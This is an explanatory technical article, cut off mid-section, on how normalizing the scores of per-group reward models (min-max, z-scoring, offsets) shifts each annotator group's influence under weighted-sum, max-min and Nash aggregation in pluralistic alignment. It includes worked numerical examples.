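# How reward normalization changes the influence of annotator groups in pluralistic alignment

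## Background: group reward models and why their scores have no common scale

Pluralistic alignment research seeks to account for disagreement among people when training language models, whereas older methods average it away as noise. Some pluralistic methods use annotator groups, which are sets of people defined by demographics or similar opinions. Developers train a reward model for each group that scores every response by how much the group likes it, then combine the groups' scores to train a single language model. The scores have no common unit or zero point, so developers commonly normalize them before combining them, by shifting and rescaling each group's scores. The choice of normalization method changes how much each group influences the language model.

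### From judgments to a trained model

Reward models are trained on human judgments of model outputs. Usually an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Some projects collect numerical ratings instead, and developers can either train a model to predict the ratings or turn them into comparisons. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) turned ratings into comparisons in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, where they built simulated users from a dataset of responses rated for helpfulness, honesty and other attributes.

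A reward model is a network fitted to such judgments so that it can also score responses nobody has judged. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring response $y$ to response $y'$ for prompt $x$ depends only on the difference of their scores:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

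A gap of 0 means that annotators choose each response 50% of the time. A gap of 1 means that they choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 4 means 98%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the sum of $\log(1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))})$ over all comparisons, where $y^+$ is the response the annotator chose and $y^-$ is the one the annotator rejected.

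Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well. In this setting the language model goes by the name of policy: for each prompt, a probability distribution over responses. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

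The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. If training reaches the true optimum, the answer has a closed form, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write with $\beta$ in the inverse role:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

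With a single reward model, adding a constant to all scores for a prompt multiplies every term by the same factor, which cancels, so the trained policy stays the same. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$. A developer with one reward model can therefore compensate for the scale of its scores by adjusting $\beta$, but a single $\beta$ cannot correct for the different scales of several reward models.

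### What a pooled model misses

Standard practice is to train one reward model on all annotators' comparisons. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show in *MaxMin-RLHF* that when annotators fall into groups that disagree, such a model converges on the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. They also prove a lower bound on the mismatch between this model's reward and a group's own reward. The bound rises as the group's share shrinks and as its preferences differ more from those of other groups. Their experiments show the same pattern.

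The second stage of training can make this worse. Suppose 80% of annotators always prefer response A and 20% always prefer response B. The pooled model scores A higher than B by $\ln 4$, about 1.4. If the starting model produces the two responses equally often, training with $\beta = 1$ yields A 80% of the time, matching the split among annotators. Training with $\beta = 0.25$ yields A more than 99% of the time.

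A pooled reward model fails differently when preferences are evenly split. The 2026 paper *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* gives the example of one user who prefers a formal response and another who prefers a casual one. The pooled model scores the two responses about equally and serves neither user.

Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the reward, a pooled Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda score, the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. Unlike simple majority rule, this favors responses that many people find acceptable over responses that some people love and others reject. A minority can therefore have some effect on the ranking, but the size of that effect depends on a rule that nobody chose.

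*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that a family of models may fit every individual but not the population. Suppose two groups of equal size each follow a Bradley-Terry model. The first gives responses A, B and C the scores 4, 2 and 0, and the second is indifferent among them. In the pooled data, A beats B 69% of the time, and B beats C equally often. A single Bradley-Terry model that matches those two figures must predict that A beats C 83% of the time, but the true figure is 74%, so no single set of scores reproduces all three.

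Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the pooled reward as the utility of a "mythical" user and ask how badly real users can fare under it on average. They measure this with distortion, the worst-case ratio between the average utility of the best available policy and that of the trained one. The distortion of the standard pipeline grows at least in proportion to how sharply users' choices respond to differences in utility, even without a KL constraint, and can grow exponentially with one. No method can avoid some loss if each user supplies only one comparison and nobody knows which users belong together.

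Checking the trained model against the whole population will not necessarily reveal any of this. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) constructs a case with two groups of equal size, one choosing an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' views still matches the overall 50%.

### Group reward models and three ways to combine them

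Group reward models address these problems by keeping the disagreement visible until someone chooses a rule for resolving it. If developers know which group each comparison came from, they can fit a Bradley-Terry model to each group's data. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) fit the models for all groups jointly, with a shared representation of responses and separate coefficients for each group, so every group's data help estimate the shared representation.

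When the groups are unknown, Chakraborty and colleagues find them by alternately assigning each annotator to the reward model that makes that person's choices most probable and refitting each model on the annotators assigned to it. This requires a record of who made each choice. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that without such a record, infinitely many mixtures of preferences produce the same overall choice frequencies. They also question the use of fixed groups, because people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and very fine groups may have too little data to train on.

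Given the group reward models, let $V_g(\pi)$ be the average score that policy $\pi$ earns from group $g$'s model. Three rules for combining the groups recur in the literature. The weighted sum gives each group a weight $w_g$ and maximizes the total:

$$\max_\pi \sum_g w_g V_g(\pi)$$

The max-min rule looks only at the group with the lowest score:

$$\max_\pi \min_g V_g(\pi)$$

The Nash rule multiplies the groups' gains over a fallback outcome, such as leaving the starting model as it is, in which group $g$ would get $d_g$:

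$$\max_\pi \prod_g \big(V_g(\pi) - d_g\big), \qquad V_g(\pi) > d_g \text{ for every } g$$

A developer can subtract the KL penalty from any of these objectives, as Chakraborty and colleagues do with max-min. Zhong and colleagues use a version of the Nash rule without an explicit fallback. They add a constant to make the scores positive, then take their geometric mean, which is equivalent to using a fallback of zero.

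Their example shows how the rules differ. Half the population gives responses A, B and C the scores 1, ½ and 0, and the other half gives them 0, ½ and 1. The three responses are indistinguishable in the pooled data, so a pooled model cannot identify B as the compromise. Separate models can, but not every rule then selects B. If the policy must settle on one response, max-min selects B because it gives each half ½, while A and C each give one half 0. The Nash rule with a fallback of zero also selects B. The equally weighted sum is 1 for all three responses, so it does not favor B.

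Everything above gives a score of 1 from the first half of the population the same weight as a score of 1 from the second, which is an assumption when the scores come from fitted models.

### What the data fix and what they leave open

The offset is the simpler case. Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on score differences, so adding a constant to all of a group's scores for a prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical result that, for a fixed set of items, comparisons determine the scores up to an additive constant, provided the comparisons connect the items well enough. The graph of wins must be strongly connected, meaning that however one divides the items into two sets, at least one item in each set has beaten an item in the other. If one set always wins, the best-fitting gap between the two sets' scores is infinite, and only regularization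 or stopping training early keeps the fitted gap finite. Since annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt has its own free constant in each group's model.

Adding a constant to a group's reward scores makes no difference for that group alone, but it can once groups are combined. Zhong and colleagues observe that although the constant they add cancels out of every comparison, its value may change which policy maximizes welfare.

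If choices follow the model, binary comparisons can reveal the scale of rewards, but not their offset. Scores of 2 and 0 predict that the first option wins 88% of the time, while scores of 4 and 0 predict 98%, so enough comparisons will distinguish the two. Gölz and colleagues likewise note that, under this assumption, many repeated comparisons by one person would reveal that person's utilities up to a shift. Poddar and colleagues write that binary comparisons carry no information about the scale of rewards, but their example shows only that the offset is free. Their two reward functions, which give a pair of states 100 and 50 or 50 and 0, fit the same choice equally well because they differ by a constant.

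What the data cannot reveal is why a gap is large. Write $u_g$ for how strongly a group cares about each response and $\lambda_g$ for how consistently its choices follow what it cares about:

$$P_g(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(\lambda_g\,[u_g(x,y) - u_g(x,y')]\big)$$

Only the product of the two enters the formula. Doubling every $u_g$ and halving $\lambda_g$ leaves each probability as it was, and the fitted score estimates $\lambda_g u_g$. Three hypothetical groups, all of which prefer A to B, show what this does:

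| Group | Strength of preference for A | Consistency | Fitted gap | Share of choices for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| R | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 73% |

Group Q cares twice as much as group P, but the two groups produce identical data. Although Q and R care equally, R's fitted gap is half the size of Q's because R's members choose less reliably.

A group's consistency also depends on how much its members agree, so disagreement shrinks the scale of its scores just as careless labelling does. If 73% of members always choose A and 27% always choose B, the fitted gap is again about 1, even if every member feels strongly.

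Researchers who need a definite scale assume one. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) infer how much weight a person places on different qualities of a text, and face the same ambiguity between the size of the weights and the sharpness of the choices. They remove it by requiring the weights to add up to one. Gölz and colleagues confine every user's utilities to the range from 0 to 1 and give all users the same sharpness. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the ordinary use of the Bradley-Terry model on mixed annotators already assumes that everyone's random errors have the same spread.

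Loosening that assumption requires making another. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which presents a dataset of clinicians' judgments on mental healthcare questions, fits a Bradley-Terry model with a separate offset and slope for each annotator. The researchers keep the offsets between −3 and 3 and the slopes between 0.5 and 2 to remove some noise while preserving most of the differences between annotators. They chose these limits by judgment, and the limits determine how much of an annotator's apparent intensity is attributed to their habits in using the scale.

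### Comparing one group's points with another's

Suppose one group's model scores a formal response 2 points above a casual one, and another group's model scores the casual response 1 point higher. An equally weighted sum selects the formal response. This is defensible if the first group cares twice as much, but much harder to defend if both groups care equally and the first group's gap is larger only because its opinions are more uniform or its annotators more careful. Choice data alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

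Economists and philosophers call this the problem of interpersonal comparison of utility. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) explains that, under mild conditions, infinitely many utility functions represent a person's preferences, because any strictly increasing transformation of one gives another. The existence of a utility function therefore doesn't imply that its units are measurable or comparable between people, and those properties determine which measures of social welfare are possible. Bradley-Terry data contain more information than a ranking, because choice frequencies also indicate the relative sizes of utility gaps within a group, but they still leave one unknown scale factor for each group.

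Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, consider people whose behavior reveals which policy is best for them but not the scale of their rewards. Doubling one person's rewards doesn't change what that person would do, but it may change which policy maximizes the sum of everyone's rewards. In the example with responses A, B and C above, doubling the second half's scores turns a three-way tie into a win for C. Alamdari and colleagues conclude that aggregation should not depend on such rescaling, and adapt voting rules that use only each person's ranking of policies. The drawback is that strength of preference no longer counts, even where there is good evidence of it.

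Poddar and colleagues replace each raw score with the probability that the user would prefer that option to others in the data, which puts all users' scores between 0 and 1. This improved the policies trained for diverse users in their simulated control tasks, but it does not make scores comparable between people. A group that chooses almost at random gets probabilities close to ½ for every option, so its inconsistency is still mistaken for weak preference.

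*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts that we can sometimes compare how good an outcome is for different people, but argues that any such comparison needs a normative justification that utility theory cannot supply. Relative utilitarianism, which scales every person's utilities to the same range before adding them, is one attempt at such a justification. A developer who divides each group's scores by their range or standard deviation also decides how many of one group's points equal one of another's, and that decision needs the same kind of justification.

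## How rescaling scores changes each group's weight

Dividing a group's scores by a number has the same effect as dividing the group's weight by that number. Suppose a developer subtracts a constant $m_g$ from group $g$'s scores, divides by $s_g$, and adds up the groups with nominal weights $w_g$:

$$\sum_g w_g\,\frac{r_g(x,y)-m_g}{s_g} \;=\; \sum_g \frac{w_g}{s_g}\,r_g(x,y)\;-\;\sum_g \frac{w_g m_g}{s_g}$$

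The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect how a weighted sum ranks them, though offsets do matter under the max-min and Nash rules. The remaining terms form a weighted sum of the original scores, in which group $g$ has an effective weight of $w_g/s_g$. Here $s_g$ is the range of the group's scores under min-max normalization and their standard deviation under z-scoring. For example, if two groups have equal nominal weights but the first group's scores span 1 point and the second's span 10, min-max normalization makes one original point from the first group count as much as ten from the second.

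Some developers express the division as a weight. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes a summarization model trained on rewards for topic and length. The developers estimate each reward's standard deviation $\sigma$ on about 5% of the training data and weight the reward by $1/\sigma$. They then double the topic reward's weight and rescale the weights to add up to one.

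Normalization therefore does not limit which compromises a developer can reach. Any result of min-max normalization can also be reached with z-scoring by changing the nominal weights, and vice versa. But normalization does determine how much influence each group has when the nominal weights are equal, which is where most developers start.

The order of weighting and normalizing also matters. Tripling a group's scores before z-scoring also triples their standard deviation, so the factor of three cancels. *RVPO* (2026) describes a case in which developers multiplied pass-or-fail scores on medical criteria by priorities such as 1.0 for essential criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. Z-scoring each criterion afterwards canceled the priorities. A developer who wants one group to count three times as much has to multiply that group's scores by three after normalizing them.

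### A separate temperature for each group

The KL-regularized optimum shows what effective weights do to the trained policy. Putting the normalized sum in place of the single reward gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\sum_g \frac{w_g\,r_g(x,y)}{s_g\,\beta}\Big)$$

Each group's original scores have their own temperature, $\beta s_g/w_g$. When this temperature is high, even large differences in the group's scores barely change the policy. If $\beta = 1$ and the group's nominal weight is 1, a 10-point difference between two responses multiplies the odds of the higher-scored one by about 22,000 without rescaling, and by about 2.7 if the developer divides the scores by 10.

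The same formula describes a product of policies. Let $\pi_g$ be the policy that training on group $g$'s original scores alone would give, with the same $\beta$ and the same starting model. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, show that the optimum for a linear combination of rewards is then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\prod_g\left(\frac{\pi_g(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{w_g/s_g}$$

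The effective weights are now exponents. If they add up to one, the starting model cancels out and the result is a weighted geometric mean of the groups' policies. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (2026) identifies this mean as a logarithmic opinion pool, an established way of merging probability forecasts. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) used it to combine trained models without retraining them.

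These identities are exact only if training reaches the optimum. To test how far real training departs from the optimum, Hamidieh and colleagues trained small language models on single rewards, composed them with the formula, and compared the result with a model trained directly on the combined reward. The composition recovered most of the gain in reward, often with errors about as large as the difference between two training runs. Their rewards were text statistics and general-purpose reward models rather than annotator groups' scores, but the derivation holds for rewards from any source.

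Rewards can also be divided by a level of reward instead of a range or standard deviation. *MORAL* (Peschl et al., 2022) infers a reward function from each of several experts' demonstrations and divides it by the total reward that a policy imitating that expert earns. Adding a constant to an expert's scores changes this divisor, and therefore the expert's effective weight, but would not change a range or standard deviation. The arbitrary scale does less damage in this method than in a sum with fixed weights, because the algorithm learns the weights from a person's comparisons between pairs of the resulting behaviors.

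### Six responses and two groups

A small example shows how much a group's weight depends on the divisor. Two groups with equal nominal weights score six responses, a to f, to one prompt. Group A likes a, b and c equally and scores the other three zero. Group B strongly favors f and mildly likes a.

| Response | Group A | Group B | Raw sum | Sum after min-max | Sum after dividing by standard deviation |
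|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 3 | **1.2** | 2.55 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| e | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f | 0 | 10 | **10** | 1.0 | **2.74** |

Group A's scores have a range of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while Group B's have a range of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.65. Full z-scoring would also subtract the means, which would lower every total in the last column by 1.55 without changing the order.

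The raw sum favors f by a wide margin, min-max normalization favors a, and z-scoring favors f again. Let $\lambda$ be group B's effective weight divided by group A's. In group A's points, a is worth $1 + 2\lambda$ and f is worth $10\lambda$, so f wins whenever $\lambda$ exceeds 1/8. Without normalization, $\lambda$ is 1. Min-max normalization lowers it to 0.1, just under the threshold, and z-scoring lowers it to 0.137, just over it. Both methods remove most of the weight group B had in the raw sum, but the small difference between their values of $\lambda$ changes which option wins.

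That difference affects a trained model more when $\beta$ is smaller, because optimization is stronger, and even a marginal choice of divisor can then change the model's behavior almost completely. If the starting model produces the six responses equally often and $\beta = 1$, the policy trained on min-max scores gives a 25% of the time and f 20%, while the policy trained on z-scores gives a 28% of the time and f 34%. With $\beta = 0.1$, a is 7.4 times as likely as f under min-max scores, and f is 6.7 times as likely as a under z-scores.

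Part of the difference at a fixed $\beta$ arises because z-scoring increases both groups' effective weights here, which moves the policy further from the starting model. Doubling $\beta$ for the z-scored version gives group A the same temperature in both cases. Response f still leads, by 26% to 24%, so the winner changes because of the ratio of the weights, not their overall size.

### Why the range and the standard deviation disagree

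Take a group that gives one score to a fraction $p$ of the responses and a lower score to all the others. Min-max normalization always sets the gap between the two scores to 1. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ times the gap, so after z-scoring the gap is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

This gap equals 2 if the group likes half the responses, 2.7 if it likes one in six, 4.6 if it likes one in twenty and 10 if it likes one in a hundred. A group that likes fewer responses therefore has more influence in favor of each one. Z-scoring helps group B more than min-max normalization does because group B puts nearly all its support behind one of the six responses, while group A likes half of them. The formula is symmetric in $p$ and $1-p$, so a group that accepts all but one response in a hundred also has a gap of 10, and its scores weigh heavily against that response.

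Min-max normalization has the opposite bias. In an example with a hundred responses, one group scores half of them 1 and the other half −1. A second group gives the same scores, except for one response it scores 10 and another it scores −10. Both groups put a gap of 2 points between an ordinary good response and an ordinary bad one. But the two extreme scores widen the second group's range to 20, so min-max normalization shrinks its ordinary gap to 0.1, while the first group's becomes 1. Under z-scoring, the gaps are 1.16 for the second group and 2 for the first. On nearly every choice, the first group therefore outweighs the second by ten to one under min-max normalization, compared with 1.7 to one under z-scoring.

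MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, use an example like this to argue against normalizing by range. They write mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is correct, a problem with the same form as comparing utilities between people. In their example, Sophie has 1% confidence in a theory that forbids all lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose best and worst outcomes involve ten billion lives. Because the first theory sorts all options into two classes, scaling both theories to the same range makes a single lie as bad as ten billion lives of agony. Sophie therefore may not lie to a murderer to save her family, even though she almost entirely rejects the theory that forbids it.

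MacAskill and colleagues also explain what the two divisors, the standard deviation and the range, measure. A group that scores all responses equally does not affect how the summed scores rank them, so one way to express a group's influence is the distance between its scores and the nearest set of equal scores. Euclidean distance gives a result proportional to the standard deviation. Counting only the largest deviation gives a result proportional to the range, and averaging the absolute deviations gives the mean absolute distance from the median. They tentatively prefer the standard deviation but concede that Euclidean distance is not obviously the correct choice.

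In the six-response example, the median-based divisor makes $\lambda$ 0.25, and another of their proposals, the average difference between two options, makes it 0.16. Response f wins with both, so of the divisors considered here only the range favors a. This is little reason to reject a, because the other three divisors all give group B more weight for concentrating its support. The standard deviation has a further weakness with scores of this shape, since standardizing may work poorly when a distribution is very skewed or has long tails (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011, *Ratings and rankings*).

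### Equal coefficients and unequal shares

Z-scoring with equal nominal weights gives every group the same spread and the same coefficient. The groups can still contribute unequally to the total, because the variance of a sum also depends on how its parts correlate. Beauducel and Kock (2026) give this reason in *Purely analytic composites* for calling the idea of equal contributions erroneous.

Let $z_g$ be group $g$'s z-scores, $\rho_{gh}$ the correlation between groups $g$ and $h$, and $S = \sum_h w_h z_h$ the combined score. One natural measure of group $g$'s share of the variance in $S$ is

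$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_g z_g,\,S)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)} \;=\; \frac{w_g\sum_h w_h\,\rho_{gh}}{\sum_{k}\sum_{h} w_k w_h\,\rho_{kh}}$$

Suppose three groups each have a weight of 1. Two have identical standardized scores, and the third group's scores are uncorrelated with theirs. The combined score is $2z_1 + z_3$, with a variance of $4 + 1 = 5$. Each of the identical groups has a covariance of 2 with the combined score, and the third group has a covariance of 1. The groups therefore account for 40, 40 and 20 percent of the variance, although their weights are equal.

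Psychometricians have called this share the "effective weight", which differs from the coefficient $w/s$. Paruolo and colleagues object that the share can be negative and so cannot literally be a portion of the variance. For example, if the third group's scores were the exact opposite of the other two groups', the shares would be 100, 100 and −100 percent.

Paruolo and colleagues prefer a measure of importance that, for linear relationships, equals the squared correlation between a component and the total. Their example is a dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, standardizes all three and adds them with equal weights. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and publications are unrelated to either, the squared correlation with the total is 0.66 for both teaching and administration but 0.23 for publications. A researcher could reasonably complain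 that publications count for little in the formula. Paruolo and colleagues also examined six real indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. The stated weights rarely matched the measured importance, and in most cases no set of nonnegative weights could have produced the importance the developers intended.

Beauducel and Kock correct for correlations between components by multiplying the desired weights by the inverse of the correlation matrix. Each component then has exactly the intended correlation with the total. If two of three groups are almost identical, they get coefficients of about ½ each and the third gets 1, so the pair counts as a single group. This removes double counting in financial indices, the application Beauducel and Kock have in mind. But two groups of annotators who agree are still two sets of people, and there is no obvious reason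 to halve each group's weight because they agree.

The correction can even give a group a negative weight. Suppose group M's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with those of each of two other groups, whose scores are uncorrelated with each other. Equalizing the three groups' correlations with the total requires coefficients of −0.71 for M and 1.43 for each of the others. If the other groups' scores are held fixed, a response that M likes better then gets a lower total. Equal variance shares are therefore a poor target for a developer who wants to treat groups equally, though unequal shares are a useful warning that some groups will reinforce one another.

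### Removing one group

What people usually want to know is whether the model would behave differently without a given group. A direct test is to set the group's weight to zero, recompute the result, and compare. Paruolo and colleagues mention a version of this test for composite indices, in which analysts include or exclude single variables. With group reward models, the developer has to hold fixed everything else, including the other groups' divisors, and must decide what counts as a change. Two candidates are the top-scoring response and the fraction of the policy's probability that moves from some responses to others. For the six-response example with $\beta = 1$ and a starting model that produces all responses equally often, the test gives:

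| | Raw scores | Min-max | Z-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top response with both groups | f | a | f |
| Top response without group A | f | f | f |
| Top response without group B | a, b, c tied | a, b, c tied | a, b, c tied |
| Probability that moves without group A | under 0.1% | 24% | 44% |
| Probability that moves without group B | 91% | 11% | 30% |

When raw scores are summed, group A has virtually no influence. Under z-scoring, the two measures of influence give different results. Removing group A leaves f with the highest score, so group A has no influence over a system that always gives the highest-scoring response. But removing group A shifts more of the policy's probability than removing group B does, because group A's scores keep b and c likely enough that f makes up only about a third of all responses. A claim about a group's influence therefore needs to specify whether the system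 picks one response or samples from a distribution.

Removing a group at a fixed $\beta$ also weakens the total pull away from the starting model. To separate the two effects, a developer can raise the remaining groups' weights in proportion and rerun the test.

For small changes in weight there is a formula. With $\tilde r_g$ for group $g$'s normalized scores, differentiating the KL-regularized optimum gives the effect of $w_g$ on the average score that any group $h$ gets for a prompt:

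$$\frac{\partial V_h}{\partial w_g} \;=\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big(r_h(x,y),\,\tilde r_g(x,y)\big)$$

The covariance is computed over the responses that the trained policy produces. A group with a large effective weight can therefore have almost no marginal influence if the policy mostly produces responses that the group scores about the same. A group's influence can't be determined from its own scores alone, because it also depends on the other groups' scores and on the starting model.

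The removal test's main flaw is that it can miss the influence of groups with redundant scores. Suppose three groups have identical scores and outvote a fourth. Removing any one of the four groups doesn't change the winner, so the test assigns each of them zero influence, even though the three together determine the winner. Distinguishing those three from the fourth requires removing several groups at once.

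Z-scoring does equalize influence on average over cases where the parties' preferences are unknown. *Statistical normalization methods* also includes a voting argument for this, which *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) summarizes. Under strong assumptions of ignorance about what the parties want, equal variances make all parties equally likely to change which option comes out best. A developer who has trained the group reward models is no longer ignorant, and can see which groups' scores coincide. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* adds the objection that a party may expect to lose from the compromise under variance normalization. In the six-response example, Group A loses if the system always gives the top response, f, because it gets 0 from f and would have gotten 0.5 on average from the starting model.

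### Normalizing each group or only the total

Developers sometimes add the groups' scores first and then normalize the sum. This puts the combined score on a convenient scale for training but doesn't change the groups' relative weights. If $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the raw sum, group $g$'s effective weight is $w_g/\sigma_R$, with the same divisor for every group.

In the six-response example, the raw sums 3, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 10 have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 3.5. After z-scoring, response f scores 2.14 and response a scores 0.14. Response f still wins, and group B's scores account for nearly all the variation in the total.

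This order of steps is common in training with several rewards. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares each response with the others in its sampled batch. Developers sum all the rewards, then subtract the batch mean and divide by the batch standard deviation. The paper's method instead normalizes each reward before adding them together, which is known as decoupled normalization.

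In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two rewards, one for how many sampled responses share the same final answer and one for the model's confidence in the words it generates. The first reward lies between 0 and 1, while the scale of the second depends on vocabulary size. When they normalized only the combined reward, the confidence reward dominated the training gradient by roughly a factor of ten, and accuracy fell. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in speech synthesis. Without the step that divides each reward by its standard deviation, estimated audio quality rose faster and similarity to the target speaker rose more slowly, which is consistent with the larger spread of the audio-quality reward.

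Neither experiment involved annotator groups. The closest evidence on people comes from *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024). In it, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues studied professional translators marking errors in machine translations. Harsh raters produce scores of greater magnitude than lenient ones, so they dominate a ranking based on average scores. The researchers simulated repeated studies from nearly 140,000 ratings. They recommend z-scoring each rater's scores, but only weakly, because the clearest gains came in study designs they advise against for other reasons. They also tested an alternative that deliberately gives more weight to raters who find more errors, because those raters may be more thorough.

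Normalizing only the total reward makes sense when the original scales already mean something. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), which describes a system that plans tasks on mobile phones, rejects separate normalization because dividing each reward by its own standard deviation changes its effective weight and can reorder the results. Its developers had deliberately set the balance between their rewards and wanted to keep it. Nobody sets the balance between group reward models that way, so normalizing only the total gives more weight to groups whose scores have a large spread, whether or not their members feel strongly.

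## How the zero point decides who counts as worst off

Normalization can add a constant to a group's scores as well as stretch them. This shift doesn't affect how a weighted sum ranks responses. But the max-min rule compares one group's score with another's, so a shift can change which group's score is lower.

In the example with six responses, response a gives group A 1 point and group B 2, while f gives them 0 and 10. On raw scores, max-min picks a, because every other response gives at least one group 0. Subtracting 5 from all of group B's scores changes the choice to f, because a now gives group B −3, while the lower score for f is still group A's 0. Any constant above 2 has this effect, even though group B still prefers f to a by 8 points and its reward model predicts the same choices as before. Adding 1 to group B's raw scores instead shifts influence to group A. Group B's scores are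 then never below group A's, so only group A's scores count, and a, b and c tie.

If the policy can mix responses, the change is gradual. With no KL penalty and a constant $c$ between 1 and 10, the best mixture gives response a with probability $(10-c)/9$ and response f otherwise. Each extra point subtracted from group B's scores therefore moves about 11 percentage points of probability from a to f.

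Comparisons don't determine a reward model's zero point, so it depends on arbitrary factors such as the network's initial weights. If a developer applies max-min to raw scores, those factors can determine which group counts as worst off.

### How an offset becomes a weight

Max-min looks very different from a weighted sum, but its solution is the solution of a weighted sum whose weights depend on the scores. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, use this fact to build a method called Mixing Preference Optimization. With the KL penalty included, a minimax theorem lets them swap the order of the two optimizations:

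$$\max_\pi \min_g V_g(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;=\; \min_{\lambda}\max_\pi \sum_g \lambda_g V_g(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The weights $\lambda_g$ are nonnegative and add up to one. For fixed weights, the inner problem on the right maximizes the ordinary weighted sum. The outer problem then chooses the weights that make this maximum as low as possible, which puts more weight on groups with low scores. Subtracting a positive constant $c_g$ from group $g$'s scores lowers the total by $\lambda_g c_g$. This reduction grows with the group's weight, so that weight tends to rise.

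An offset can give a great deal of influence to a group that had none. In the earlier example with six responses, suppose that $\beta = 1$ and the starting model produces each response equally often. On raw scores, group A gets all the weight, so the max-min policy is the same as if it were trained on group A alone, with a, b and c at 24% each and f at 9%. Subtracting the 5 points raises group B's weight from 0 to 0.23 and f's share of responses to 50%.

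In this version of the rule, $V_g$ is an average over prompts, so only the average of a group's constants matters. A rule that finds the lowest group score separately for each prompt is more sensitive to these constants, because they can differ from prompt to prompt. *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024), an early version of *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, uses such a per-prompt rule.

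### Three places to put the zero

Zhong and colleagues set the zero point by subtracting each group's lowest score for the prompt, so a group's score becomes its gain over the response it likes least. Z-scoring subtracts the mean instead. If the developer computes the mean over responses from the starting model, a group's shifted score is its gain over what that model gives it on average.

Wang and colleagues use a third offset:

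$$\tilde r_g(x,y) = r_g(x,y) - \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[e^{\,r_g(x,y')/\beta}\Big]$$

The subtracted term has a simple meaning. It is the highest value of average score minus KL penalty that any policy can reach for group $g$ alone on that prompt. MPO therefore measures from the top, where the other two offsets measure from the bottom and the middle. Since $\tilde r_g = \beta\log(\pi_g/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_g$ is again the policy that training on group $g$ alone would give, the objective for one group simplifies to

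$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde r_g] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_g)$$

The worst-off group under MPO is the one whose own ideal policy is farthest from the compromise, and the method makes that largest distance as small as possible. In the six-response example, the three offsets give these results:

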